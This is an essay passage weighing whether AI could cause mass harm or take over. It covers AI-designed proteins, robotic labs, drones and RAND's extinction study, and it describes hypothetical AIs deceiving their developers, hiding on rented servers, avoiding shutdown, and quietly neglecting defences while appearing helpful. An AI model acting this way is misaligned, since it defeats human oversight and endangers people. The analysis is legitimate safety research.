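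Chail, however, would have made a poor co-conspirator. One of the psychiatrists thought he was psychotic at the time, and his attack failed within minutes of an officer seeing him. The people a chatbot can most easily influence may often be too ill or isolated to carry out a long and difficult project. These cases therefore don't refute Lee's doubt that an AI could win the loyalty of a significant number of capable people, although his reason for it, that an AI can have no friends, looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

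### Anyone at all, or one person in particular

An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people can persuade some of them to do harm even if its chance of persuading each one is tiny. Suppose one user in a million would commit a violent act if a chatbot encouraged it. Among 500 million users, that is 500 people. But if a plan required one particular person, such as the head of a certain laboratory, the same rate would mean a one-in-a-million chance of persuading that person.

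The experiments suggest that tailoring the message would not improve those odds much, since personal information added less than half a point. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, and the head of a laboratory knows a lot about what would be dangerous to make there. An AI would have to get the person's attention first, though that might be easy if the person already used it every day at work.

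An AI could also look for someone already willing to cause harm instead of trying to persuade someone who isn't. People tell chatbots about their jobs, debts and grievances, and a system with access to all those conversations could search them for somebody who was both willing and well placed. If one user in a million is willing and one in 10,000 works in a suitable laboratory, the expected number of users who are both, out of 500 million, is 0.05, so there is probably nobody. If one in 10,000 is willing instead, the expected number is five.

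Both calculations assume that laboratory staff are as easy to influence as everyone else. This is probably too pessimistic, since employers screen them and colleagues may notice if they start behaving strangely. The proportion of people whom a chatbot could talk into serious violence is also unknown and may change as the models improve. Small changes in that proportion would greatly affect the chance of success of a plan that needed only one willing person in the right job.

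## Could an AI without hands obtain laboratories, weapons or robots?

A plan that needs one willing person in a laboratory also needs something for that person to make. An AI might design a new substance, machine or weapon, but people or machines would still have to produce it. Sceptics think a program without a body could not get its designs made. Their opponents reply that anyone with a computer and some money can already have new objects made to order.

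### Szilard and the atomic bomb

Lee's main example in Understanding AI is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939, soon after other scientists split the uranium atom, he realized that such a reaction could power a bomb. He could not build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The government at first provided about $6,000 for experiments. The Manhattan Project eventually followed and cost billions of dollars.

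Szilard also lost control of his idea. In July 1945 he organized a petition in which project scientists urged President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan public terms of surrender. It probably never reached Truman. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need a great deal of help, and that the helpers would probably end up owning the weapon.

The example partly counts against the sceptics, because a letter did help to start the project. But the government had its own reason to act on it, since it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. An AI that relied on persuading a state could expect to get only the weapons that the state already wanted. Losing control of the weapon would ruin a plan for takeover, but it might matter much less to an AI that only wanted the damage done.

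### Tools that depend on other tools

Lee also quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who describes technology as a stack in which "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them". Making a computer chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars and uses machines that only a few companies can build. Those companies need lenses, pumps and very pure chemicals from other specialists. Even a genius who understood all of it would have to start with the tools already available.

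A customer doesn't have to own any of these layers, though. The program that ordered a steel bracket in the earlier example used a milling machine, a steelworks and a power grid by paying one invoice. The layers become a bigger obstacle the more an object differs from things already on sale. An unusually shaped bracket differs very little, but an atomic bomb differs greatly, and the few plants that enrich uranium don't sell to unknown buyers.

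### Experiments take time

Even an inventor with every tool available has to test whether the invention works. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses that word for the mistaken belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without testing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to collect them, and thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science but denies that it will produce great inventions within days.

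The essay quotes a scenario that Kelly finds ridiculous. In it, a new superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails rush orders to a dozen online laboratories. Two days later, FedEx delivers it proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building tiny machines.

Parts of this scenario are now ordinary. Programs can predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, and companies make proteins for customers who send them only a sequence of letters. The self-assembling device does not exist. The folding programs also support Kelly's point to some extent, because they learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists worked out in laboratories over about 50 years. But an AI can use results that already exist, so it has to wait only for experiments that nobody has done.

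### Designing a protein and having it made

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, whose order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Drug researchers often want a *binder*, a protein shaped to stick to a particular spot on another protein, for instance to block a signal that causes inflammation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design binders by reasoning and writing code.

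*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main test, in which OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 five human proteins as targets and the model proposed three-dimensional shapes for small proteins meant to bind to them. A specialized biology program then chose the amino acids, and two other programs picked the most promising candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets. Thirty-five did, or about 11 per cent. One target accounted for 18 of these and another for one.

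For comparison, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) cites the 19 per cent success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design program, although the two tests used different sets of targets. GPT-6.2 did much better when it altered proteins that already worked. It rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies in 182 ways, and 70 per cent of the new versions still bound.

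A failure rate of 89 per cent matters little when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs together. If each design independently had an 11 per cent chance of working, a batch of 40 would contain at least one success about 99 per cent of the time. The Manhattan Project could not build 40 plutonium factories to find one that worked. Trial and error suits an AI with a budget best when each trial is small, cheap and quick to measure.

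In August, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had designed protein binders for 16 targets without any human decision about the designs. Claude read up on each target, installed free specialized programs, ran them on rented computers for one or two days, and returned a ranked list of 30 designs. Two contract laboratories made every design exactly as Claude had delivered it. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. For the other targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound.

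In a recent open competition for one of the targets, 9 of 245 entries bound to it. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 did, and the best bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry. Claude did start with expert instructions about 16,000 words long. Only about a third of them concerned the science, and most of the rest explained how to keep a long project on schedule and within budget.

People chose the targets, paid for the computing, placed the orders and interpreted the results. An AI with its own aims could choose its own targets, and it could send orders and payments as messages. The hardest steps to replace were in the two laboratories, where staff and machines handled the material, but those laboratories work for paying customers. To get this kind of object made, an AI would therefore need money and a believable identity more than hands.

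### Laboratories that take orders from software

Some laboratories have automated much of the handling too. In 2025 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a Ginkgo Bioworks robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein that glows green. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost to 40 per cent below that of the best earlier recipe.

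| Step | Anthropic's binders | OpenAI's cheaper protein |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People | People |
| Designing | Claude | GPT-5 |
| Arranging the laboratory | People | People |
| Handling the material | Two contract laboratories | Robots, with technicians' help |
| Interpreting the results | People | GPT-5 |

Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to study the data and propose new experiments, or roughly six hours in a project that took about two months. A model that thought ten times as fast would have saved less than a day, which illustrates Kelly's argument well.

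But OpenAI and Ginkgo saved time in other ways. The robots tested thousands of mixtures in parallel, and the researchers used a method that makes proteins without living cells, so they didn't have to wait for cells to grow. An AI in a hurry could also choose problems with quick experiments, unless its plan depended on how a disease spreads or how a machine wears out.

The robots also needed staff to prepare the ingredients and improve the procedures. When GPT-5 put so many ingredients into a mixture that the recipe called for a negative amount of water, technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests how the work is divided elsewhere. If students can fix a robot from bed, some of the repair work must go through a digital channel, and a capable AI might take that part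 over. Physical tasks such as refilling a bottle would still need someone in the laboratory.

Google has built a similar system, which checks a constantly updated computer model of the workbench before it lets a robot move. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the AI at one stage judged a molecule to be an improvement, then changed its approach after a comparison test showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences and supervise the robots.

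Physics experiments can be easier to hand over to AI, because electronic signals control many of the instruments. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes AI agents that chose their own research question about the magnetic behaviour of diamond and tested their answer with microwave pulses. The first results agreed with their theory, but the agents noticed that the signal had been drifting, so they rejected the results and ran a better experiment. They learned something new about the physical world, but in a laboratory that people had built and equipped for them.

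Outsiders can now hire robotic laboratories too. In March 2026 Ginkgo began accepting experiments from researchers anywhere, at prices from $39 a run. It is also building a laboratory with 97 robots for PNNL, due to open by 2030. These services weaken Lee's argument that an AI would have to assemble large laboratories and skilled staff in secret, at least for work the services are willing to do. The operators can still see what they are making and decide whom to serve.

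### Who controls the steps in a biological project

Making a designed disease is the most frightening use of a hired laboratory. Lee accepts that an AI might trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory. The protein experiments fall far short of this. They produced binders, which stick to another molecule in a test but do not copy themselves or spread. OpenAI has not yet shown that its binders do anything useful once attached.

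Several parties control the steps between a harmful idea and a living organism. The AI company decides which requests its model will answer. Many firms that make DNA to order check who their customers are and compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms. Laboratories decide who may use their equipment and materials, and their staff may notice that something is wrong.

AI companies usually have two layers of protection. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs called classifiers that monitor the conversation and can block it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to have both. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused one type of dangerous request that its predecessor had usually refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Versions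 with all the safeguards on had refused throughout.

These protections mainly address people who misuse a model. If the AI itself had a harmful plan, its refusals would offer no protection, and the classifiers would help only while it was running on a system that had them. The checks at DNA suppliers and laboratories do not depend on the model's cooperation, so they matter more for this threat than for ordinary misuse.

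Developers have started testing how much laboratory work a model could manage alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated project in which the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms. The model had to run instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance, in a project that would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation gave the model an advanced, well-supplied facility, so it could not test how an AI would gain access to one.

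OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version without safeguards would devise new biological threats when given vague, open-ended requests. They found it weak at this because it struggled to combine known ideas into anything new. This result is reassuring about late 2026, but models have been improving too quickly for anyone to rely on it for long.

### Microscopic machines

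In some takeover stories, an AI stops needing laboratories by inventing machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in a 1986 book, Bostrom mentions self-replicating nanotechnology as one possible route to power, and Yudkowsky has described artificial "bacteria" with a diamond-like structure that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* proposes a more modest version, a desktop factory that would turn natural gas into precise diamond-like products. Yudkowsky's side can point out that living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves, so physics allows the general idea. But a scientific review in 2006 concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether Drexler's approach would work, and the computational physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid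 bacteria" nanobots*, found that research on building diamond-like structures this way had almost stopped. A superintelligent AI might revive it, but would have to begin with laboratory work that people have barely started. Nanotechnology is therefore a poor reason to think that an AI could do without laboratories, though an AI might discover something in this area that people have missed.

### Robots

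An AI with its own robots could do without some human helpers. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts more than four million industrial robots in the world's factories, or about one for every 800 workers. Most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a few movements, such as welding the same part of a car door. A program that took over a factory's robots could wreck the production line or injure someone standing nearby, but it could not send them out to guard a building.

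Robots that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects are much rarer. Companies were selling only thousands of humanoid robots in 2025. Lee wrote in 2023 that few robots, if any, had the dexterity to repair overhead power lines, replace failing servers or drive delivery trucks. Driving is now the weakest of these examples, since self-driving taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. People still clean and repair the taxis, though.

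*If Anyone Builds It* argues that software holds robots back more than hardware does, and cites recent progress from training control programs in fast simulations. If that is right, the number of useful robots could jump without anyone building new ones, because thousands of existing machines can receive a better program overnight. This would help most with robots that already have wheels or legs and good hands. It would not help a welding arm bolted to the floor or repair a worn-out joint.

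An AI might not need to steal robots, because companies may put it in charge of them, as Ginkgo did on a small scale in its laboratory. Lee partly shares this worry and thinks an AI takeover would become more plausible if robots did a large share of physical work.

### Military drones

Drones are more dangerous than factory robots because they can fly to a target and many already carry explosives. Ukraine alone made more than two million in 2024, according to its government. A human pilot steers most small attack drones over a video link. Some can fly the last stretch by themselves once the pilot has chosen a target, which helps when the enemy jams the signal.

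In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones to attack several Russian air bases, with the people directing the attack far from the scene. It hid 117 drones in wooden cabins on lorries and had Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, park near the bases. The roofs then opened by remote control, and the drones flew out and attacked long-range bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, with around 10 destroyed.

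An AI could in principle have sent the same commands to the drones and the same instructions to the drivers. But the attack took Ukraine about 18 months to prepare, and agents inside Russia had to put the drones into the cabins. Those agents knew what they were doing and were trying to win a war. An AI would have to find equally skilled and willing people, deceive others into helping, or take control of drones that an army had already armed and placed within range.

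Lee considers that last possibility one of the most plausible ways for AI to threaten human survival. If armies build large numbers of automated weapons, he argues, the software that controls them might malfunction or be hacked. He welcomed the American military's public commitment in 2022 not to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. A program could launch a drone through a digital channel alone if the drone were already armed, charged and waiting for a computer's order, but could do little with one that had no battery. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many weapons armies keep ready to launch this way.

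## Could the harm reach a whole society, and would the AI survive it?

A hacked compressor, a hired arsonist or an armed drone can do serious damage, but only in one place. To threaten a whole society, an AI would have to do a great deal of harm at once, or start something that spreads by itself. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could do this without being smarter than people. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, assumes AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and supposes that its copies cooperate against humanity for some unexplained reason. Their main advantage would be their numbers.

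### Several hundred million copies

Companies *train* an AI model by adjusting it again and again on enormous amounts of data, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running one copy of the finished model takes only a tiny fraction of those chips, so the company can run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that human-level AI would arrive around 2036:

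1. Training the model takes 10³⁰ calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
3. The computing power used in training could therefore run a single copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

That would be about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more chips, which might increase their number to billions.

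These were guesses about a machine that did not exist. For instance, Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Training runs have grown quickly since 2022, but the one he assumed is still 2,000 times larger than the largest known. That is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI. On Karnofsky's assumption, that much computing power would run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

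Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continues from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a training run would reach 10³⁰ calculations around 2030, well before Karnofsky's date. But the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold each year. A run of that size would cost more than 300 times as much as Grok 4's, so companies may not be able to pay for it by then.

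Epoch AI finds that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But the best models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, that if a company improves its model by using 100 times as much computing on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

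Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a more direct estimate in October 2025. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed many more tokens than that to do software jobs that take a person a day, and by this measure it equaled 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. These "workers" could do only the tasks GPT-5 was good at.

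Karnofsky's 300 million was therefore about 40 times too high for OpenAI in late 2025. That gap may not last long, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025.

### A hostile planet with an internet connection

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and that a large population of AIs without bodies should alarm them just as much.

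The comparison seriously challenges the moderate version of the objection, that the harm stays local and people can repair it. So far hackers have not caused ruinous damage at many industrial sites at once, but seven million workers would be enough to assign 700 to each of 10,000 power stations, refineries and waterworks. If they struck every site on the same night, there would not be enough repair crews or spare parts.

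Having many AI workers would not help with slow experiments, mechanical safety valves or facts about a plant that nobody has written down. The workers would also be copies of the same few models and share their blind spots, so a method that caught one might catch most of the others.

The people on the other planet also have their own farms and power stations, which nobody on Earth can reach. This gives them a large advantage over the AIs, which would be running in buildings that humans own, on electricity that humans supply.

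### The off switch

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the sites that hold most of the servers. He expects the AIs to prepare for this by behaving well until they have somewhere safer to run. They might win over human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names so that the authorities would see only an ordinary business. They might also appear to work normally for the company that runs them while using its computers for their own purposes. He thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could earn money, rent chips and multiply.

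Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them from satellite images and building permits. The largest it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. At the end of 2025 five American companies held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

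Data centres are also easy to damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks forced all three offline and disrupted banking and payments. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). A government that wanted to stop an AI could take its data centres offline by cutting their electricity, but it might hesitate because its own banks and hospitals may depend on the same buildings.

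Epoch AI's figures allow a rough test of Karnofsky's hidden refuge. OpenAI ran its 7 million digital workers on hardware equal to about 480,000 H100s, or about 15 workers per H100, and its whole fleet drew a little over a kilowatt per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 300 million workers would need around 20 million H100s, about 14 times the computing power of Colossus 2, and more than 20 gigawatts of electricity. Nobody could keep an operation that large secret. But a thousand H100s could run 15,000 workers on about a megawatt, which is as much as many ordinary businesses use.

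The estimate of 15 AI workers per chip could easily be 40 times too low or nearly 20 times too high. Even at the highest estimate, 300 million workers would need nearly half a million H100s. A population large enough to rival humanity would therefore be too big to hide, at least with hardware like today's. A hidden population could be only about the size of a large company, but that many tireless experts could still do a lot of damage, especially if they needed only one laboratory.

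The AIs would not need a refuge if nobody wanted to switch them off, so Karnofsky's suggestion that they might deceive the company running them is harder to answer than his suggestion of hidden servers. Satellite pictures show a data centre's size but not what its programs are doing. Shutting down the leading AI developers would also not be enough, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI hardware is in use elsewhere.

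The off switch is most useful early, while people know where the AI is running. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, considered what the United States might attempt alone if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He examined three options: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable. The explosions could also wreck power grids and start a nuclear war. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his conclusion applies only once those have failed or come too late.

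### Would the AI die with its maintainers?

According to the dependence version, the AI would stop working without anyone pressing a switch. Lee argues in Understanding AI that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and any AI connected to it would stop too. Power and telephone networks look automatic to their customers only because large staffs constantly repair them. Today's robots could not replace those workers.

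Lee is very probably right about today's technology. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Data centres might run for a while on whatever power stations kept going, but fuel would run out, cooling systems would fail, storms would bring down power lines and nobody would be left to make new chips.

Lee's argument gives good support to the conclusion that an AI could not survive killing everyone, but it does not follow that an AI could not do vast harm before it stopped. A guided missile depends completely on the people who build and launch it, and it destroys its target even though its own computer is destroyed on impact. Similarly, a disease would go on spreading after the data centre that helped to design it had lost power.

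An AI might not care about its own survival, might have a goal it could complete before the power failed, or might not take the power supply into account. The reason Lee gives for an AI to hold back would not apply in these cases, but it would apply to an AI with long-term plans, which would lose everything by acting too early.

An AI with long-term plans could wait until robots can do the maintenance. Companies are trying hard to build such robots, so people would be paying for the machines the AI needed. RAND warns policymakers of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In 2023 Lee thought robots that capable might be a few decades away.

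Waiting has its own risks for an AI. People could discover its intentions, and companies replace their models often. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. An AI that planned to wait ten years for good robots would have to escape from its developer, or count on its successors to want the same things.

An AI's dependence on human workers could also keep some people alive, but it would protect humanity from extinction better than it would protect most individuals. If running the power stations, networks and chip factories took 100 million people, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be a little over 1 per cent of humanity. The AI would have a reason to spare those workers, but that reason would not extend to everyone else. The workers might refuse to cooperate after a massacre, although conquerors and dictators have often forced people to work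 for them.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, without considering whether it would try.

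The team worked through three threats that people often call existential:

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland |
| Designed diseases | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Heating the planet | Plausibly, but not with carbon dioxide | Someone would have to make several hundred million tonnes of much stronger gases without being stopped |

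Killing enough people to cause human extinction would be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The team also concluded that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer calls success immensely challenging but not impossible, and thinks somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, but he does not want to halt AI development.

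RAND's last requirement restates the dependence version of the objection. The AI has to keep working after society collapses because it still has survivors to find. An AI that stopped working when the power grid failed would not cause extinction under RAND's definition, but by then it might have killed billions of people. The study is limited reassurance for the sceptics who cite it, because so much harm falls short of its standard. Vermeer himself says a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic.

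In the nuclear scenario, the team assumed that the AI had somehow gained the ability to launch every warhead, and then examined what the explosions would do. The study is therefore much better evidence of how many people would survive than of whether a program could get control of the weapons. For the moderate version, disease is probably the most worrying of the three threats, since one release could be enough and the harm would spread without further help. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months. But someone would first have to make the pathogen, and DNA suppliers and laboratories have several chances to stop that.

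Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single attack. If it took control of the world first, it could eliminate people at any pace, and could order some of them to kill others. This is a good answer to RAND's point about scattered survivors, because a government could find them much more easily than an attacker in hiding could. The objection does not explain how the AI would gain control.

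### AI 2027 and the other side's defences

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, gives one detailed answer. It assumes AI much more capable than Karnofsky's. Its *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

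In the darker of the scenario's two endings, people trust an AI called Consensus-1, which covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way. It secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The AI survives because robots already do the work that Lee said would need people.

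Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts rapid AI progress for the sake of argument, but says the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

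He roughly estimates that better air might reduce disease transmission by a factor of 4, tests that quickly tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so after an 18-fold reduction each case would lead to at most one new case, and the outbreak would stop growing.

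Buterin's own range is 10 to 20, and measles would still spread at the lower end. The calculation also assumes that the tests work. If an AI designed a disease that the tests missed, the reduction would be only sixfold. Buterin proposes equipment that constantly reads the genetic material in the environment and reports unfamiliar viruses, which would make it much harder for an infection to spread worldwide unnoticed.

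He also thinks computer security should come to favour defenders, because developers could use AI to find a program's flaws before releasing it. People could have their own AI to warn them when a persuasive AI was trying to manipulate them. He admits that these defences would fail if the hostile AI already controlled the police and armies, could hack every country's defences at once, or had convinced people that they didn't need protection. He expects a war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. But he thinks a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose. An AI that did not care about its own survival would be harder to deter.

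Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that careful preparation with the help of a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack. But he doubts that there would be a friendly AI. In the scenario, all the most capable systems are hostile by the time anyone needs protection, and people rely on those same systems to design their defences. The AIs could appear helpful by working on useful projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

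Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought this would be riskier for the AI than Kokotajlo suggested, because the developer could ask human experts to list the most promising defences independently of the AI. If the AI kept missing good ideas the experts had found, the developer's employees would have a reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that experts already disagree with AI companies about what the companies should be doing, and that nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions.

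Kokotajlo also feared that friendly AIs six months behind the hostile ones would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little when new physical infrastructure takes years to build. Slow construction would delay both an AI's factories and people's air filters, but people would need filters in millions of buildings to protect against a disease that could be released from one place.

Some of Buterin's defences do not depend on a trustworthy AI. An air filter removes germs whoever designed them, and companies already sell filters and ultraviolet lamps. But people might not install enough of them before an attack. Yudkowsky, who also joined the discussion, pointed out that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster.

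## How did small Spanish and Portuguese forces win?

Some people who fear that a small number of AIs could defeat humanity point to the sixteenth century, when tiny European expeditions beat far larger states. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the examples of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, said he was not a historian. Historians agree that few Europeans took part but disagree about why those few won, and many think the commonly cited troop numbers leave out most of the people who fought.

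### Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men and soon broke with the governor of Cuba, who had sent him. Tenochtitlan, the strongest city in the region, stood on a lake island where Mexico City is now. Its people called themselves the Mexica, though most books call them Aztecs. They and two allied cities took tribute from several million people, but they usually left conquered rulers in place and kept few troops in their lands.

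In August Cortés marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 17 horses, 50 warriors from the coast and 200 porters. He met the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had been fighting the Aztecs for nearly sixty years. A *Military History* article on HistoryNet describes several days of battle that killed 50 of the Spaniards and wounded most of the others. It estimates that the porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. Food was also running out, so the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed the expedition just by surrounding it briefly.

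Tlaxcala's leaders offered the Spaniards an alliance instead. Tlaxcala had lost its allies to the Aztecs one by one, and its leaders could expect to lose their war with the Aztecs within a couple of decades. One of them, Maxixcatl, also stood to gain at home if the war against the Spaniards failed, because his main rival's son commanded the army. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the Tlaxcalans added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to Cortés's force. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November and arrested its ruler, Moctezuma, six days later, going by the dates in the University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519*.

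The next spring the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés beat it in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520, and Cortés lost two thirds of his men, according to Fitch's *Some Interpretive Ideas* (2004).

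Cortés therefore lost his first war with the Mexica. He won the second after more Spaniards had landed and after he and his allies had spent months winning over or subduing other towns. The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521.

### How many people fought at Tenochtitlan?

According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were therefore only about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of their own side.

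| Comparison | Attackers to defenders |
|---|---|
| 500 Spaniards against an empire of, say, 5 million people | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1,000 Spaniards against the defenders | Between 1 to 80 and 1 to 300 |
| Both armies, with the fewest allies and the most defenders | 1 to 3.7 |
| Both armies, with the lower figure for each | About 1 to 1 |
| Both armies, with the higher figure for each | 1 to 1.5 |
| Both armies, with the most allies and the fewest defenders | 2.5 to 1 |

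The popular picture of hundreds against millions comes from the first row, which compares Spanish soldiers with everyone who lived in the empire, including children and the many subjects who fought for Cortés. Counting the allies improves the odds by a factor of thousands, and the attackers may well have had the larger army.

The Spanish figure is fairly well established. At a review in late April 1521, Cortés counted a little over 900 men, of whom 86 had horses and 118 had crossbows or guns. Other estimates go up to about 1,400 because more men arrived during the war.

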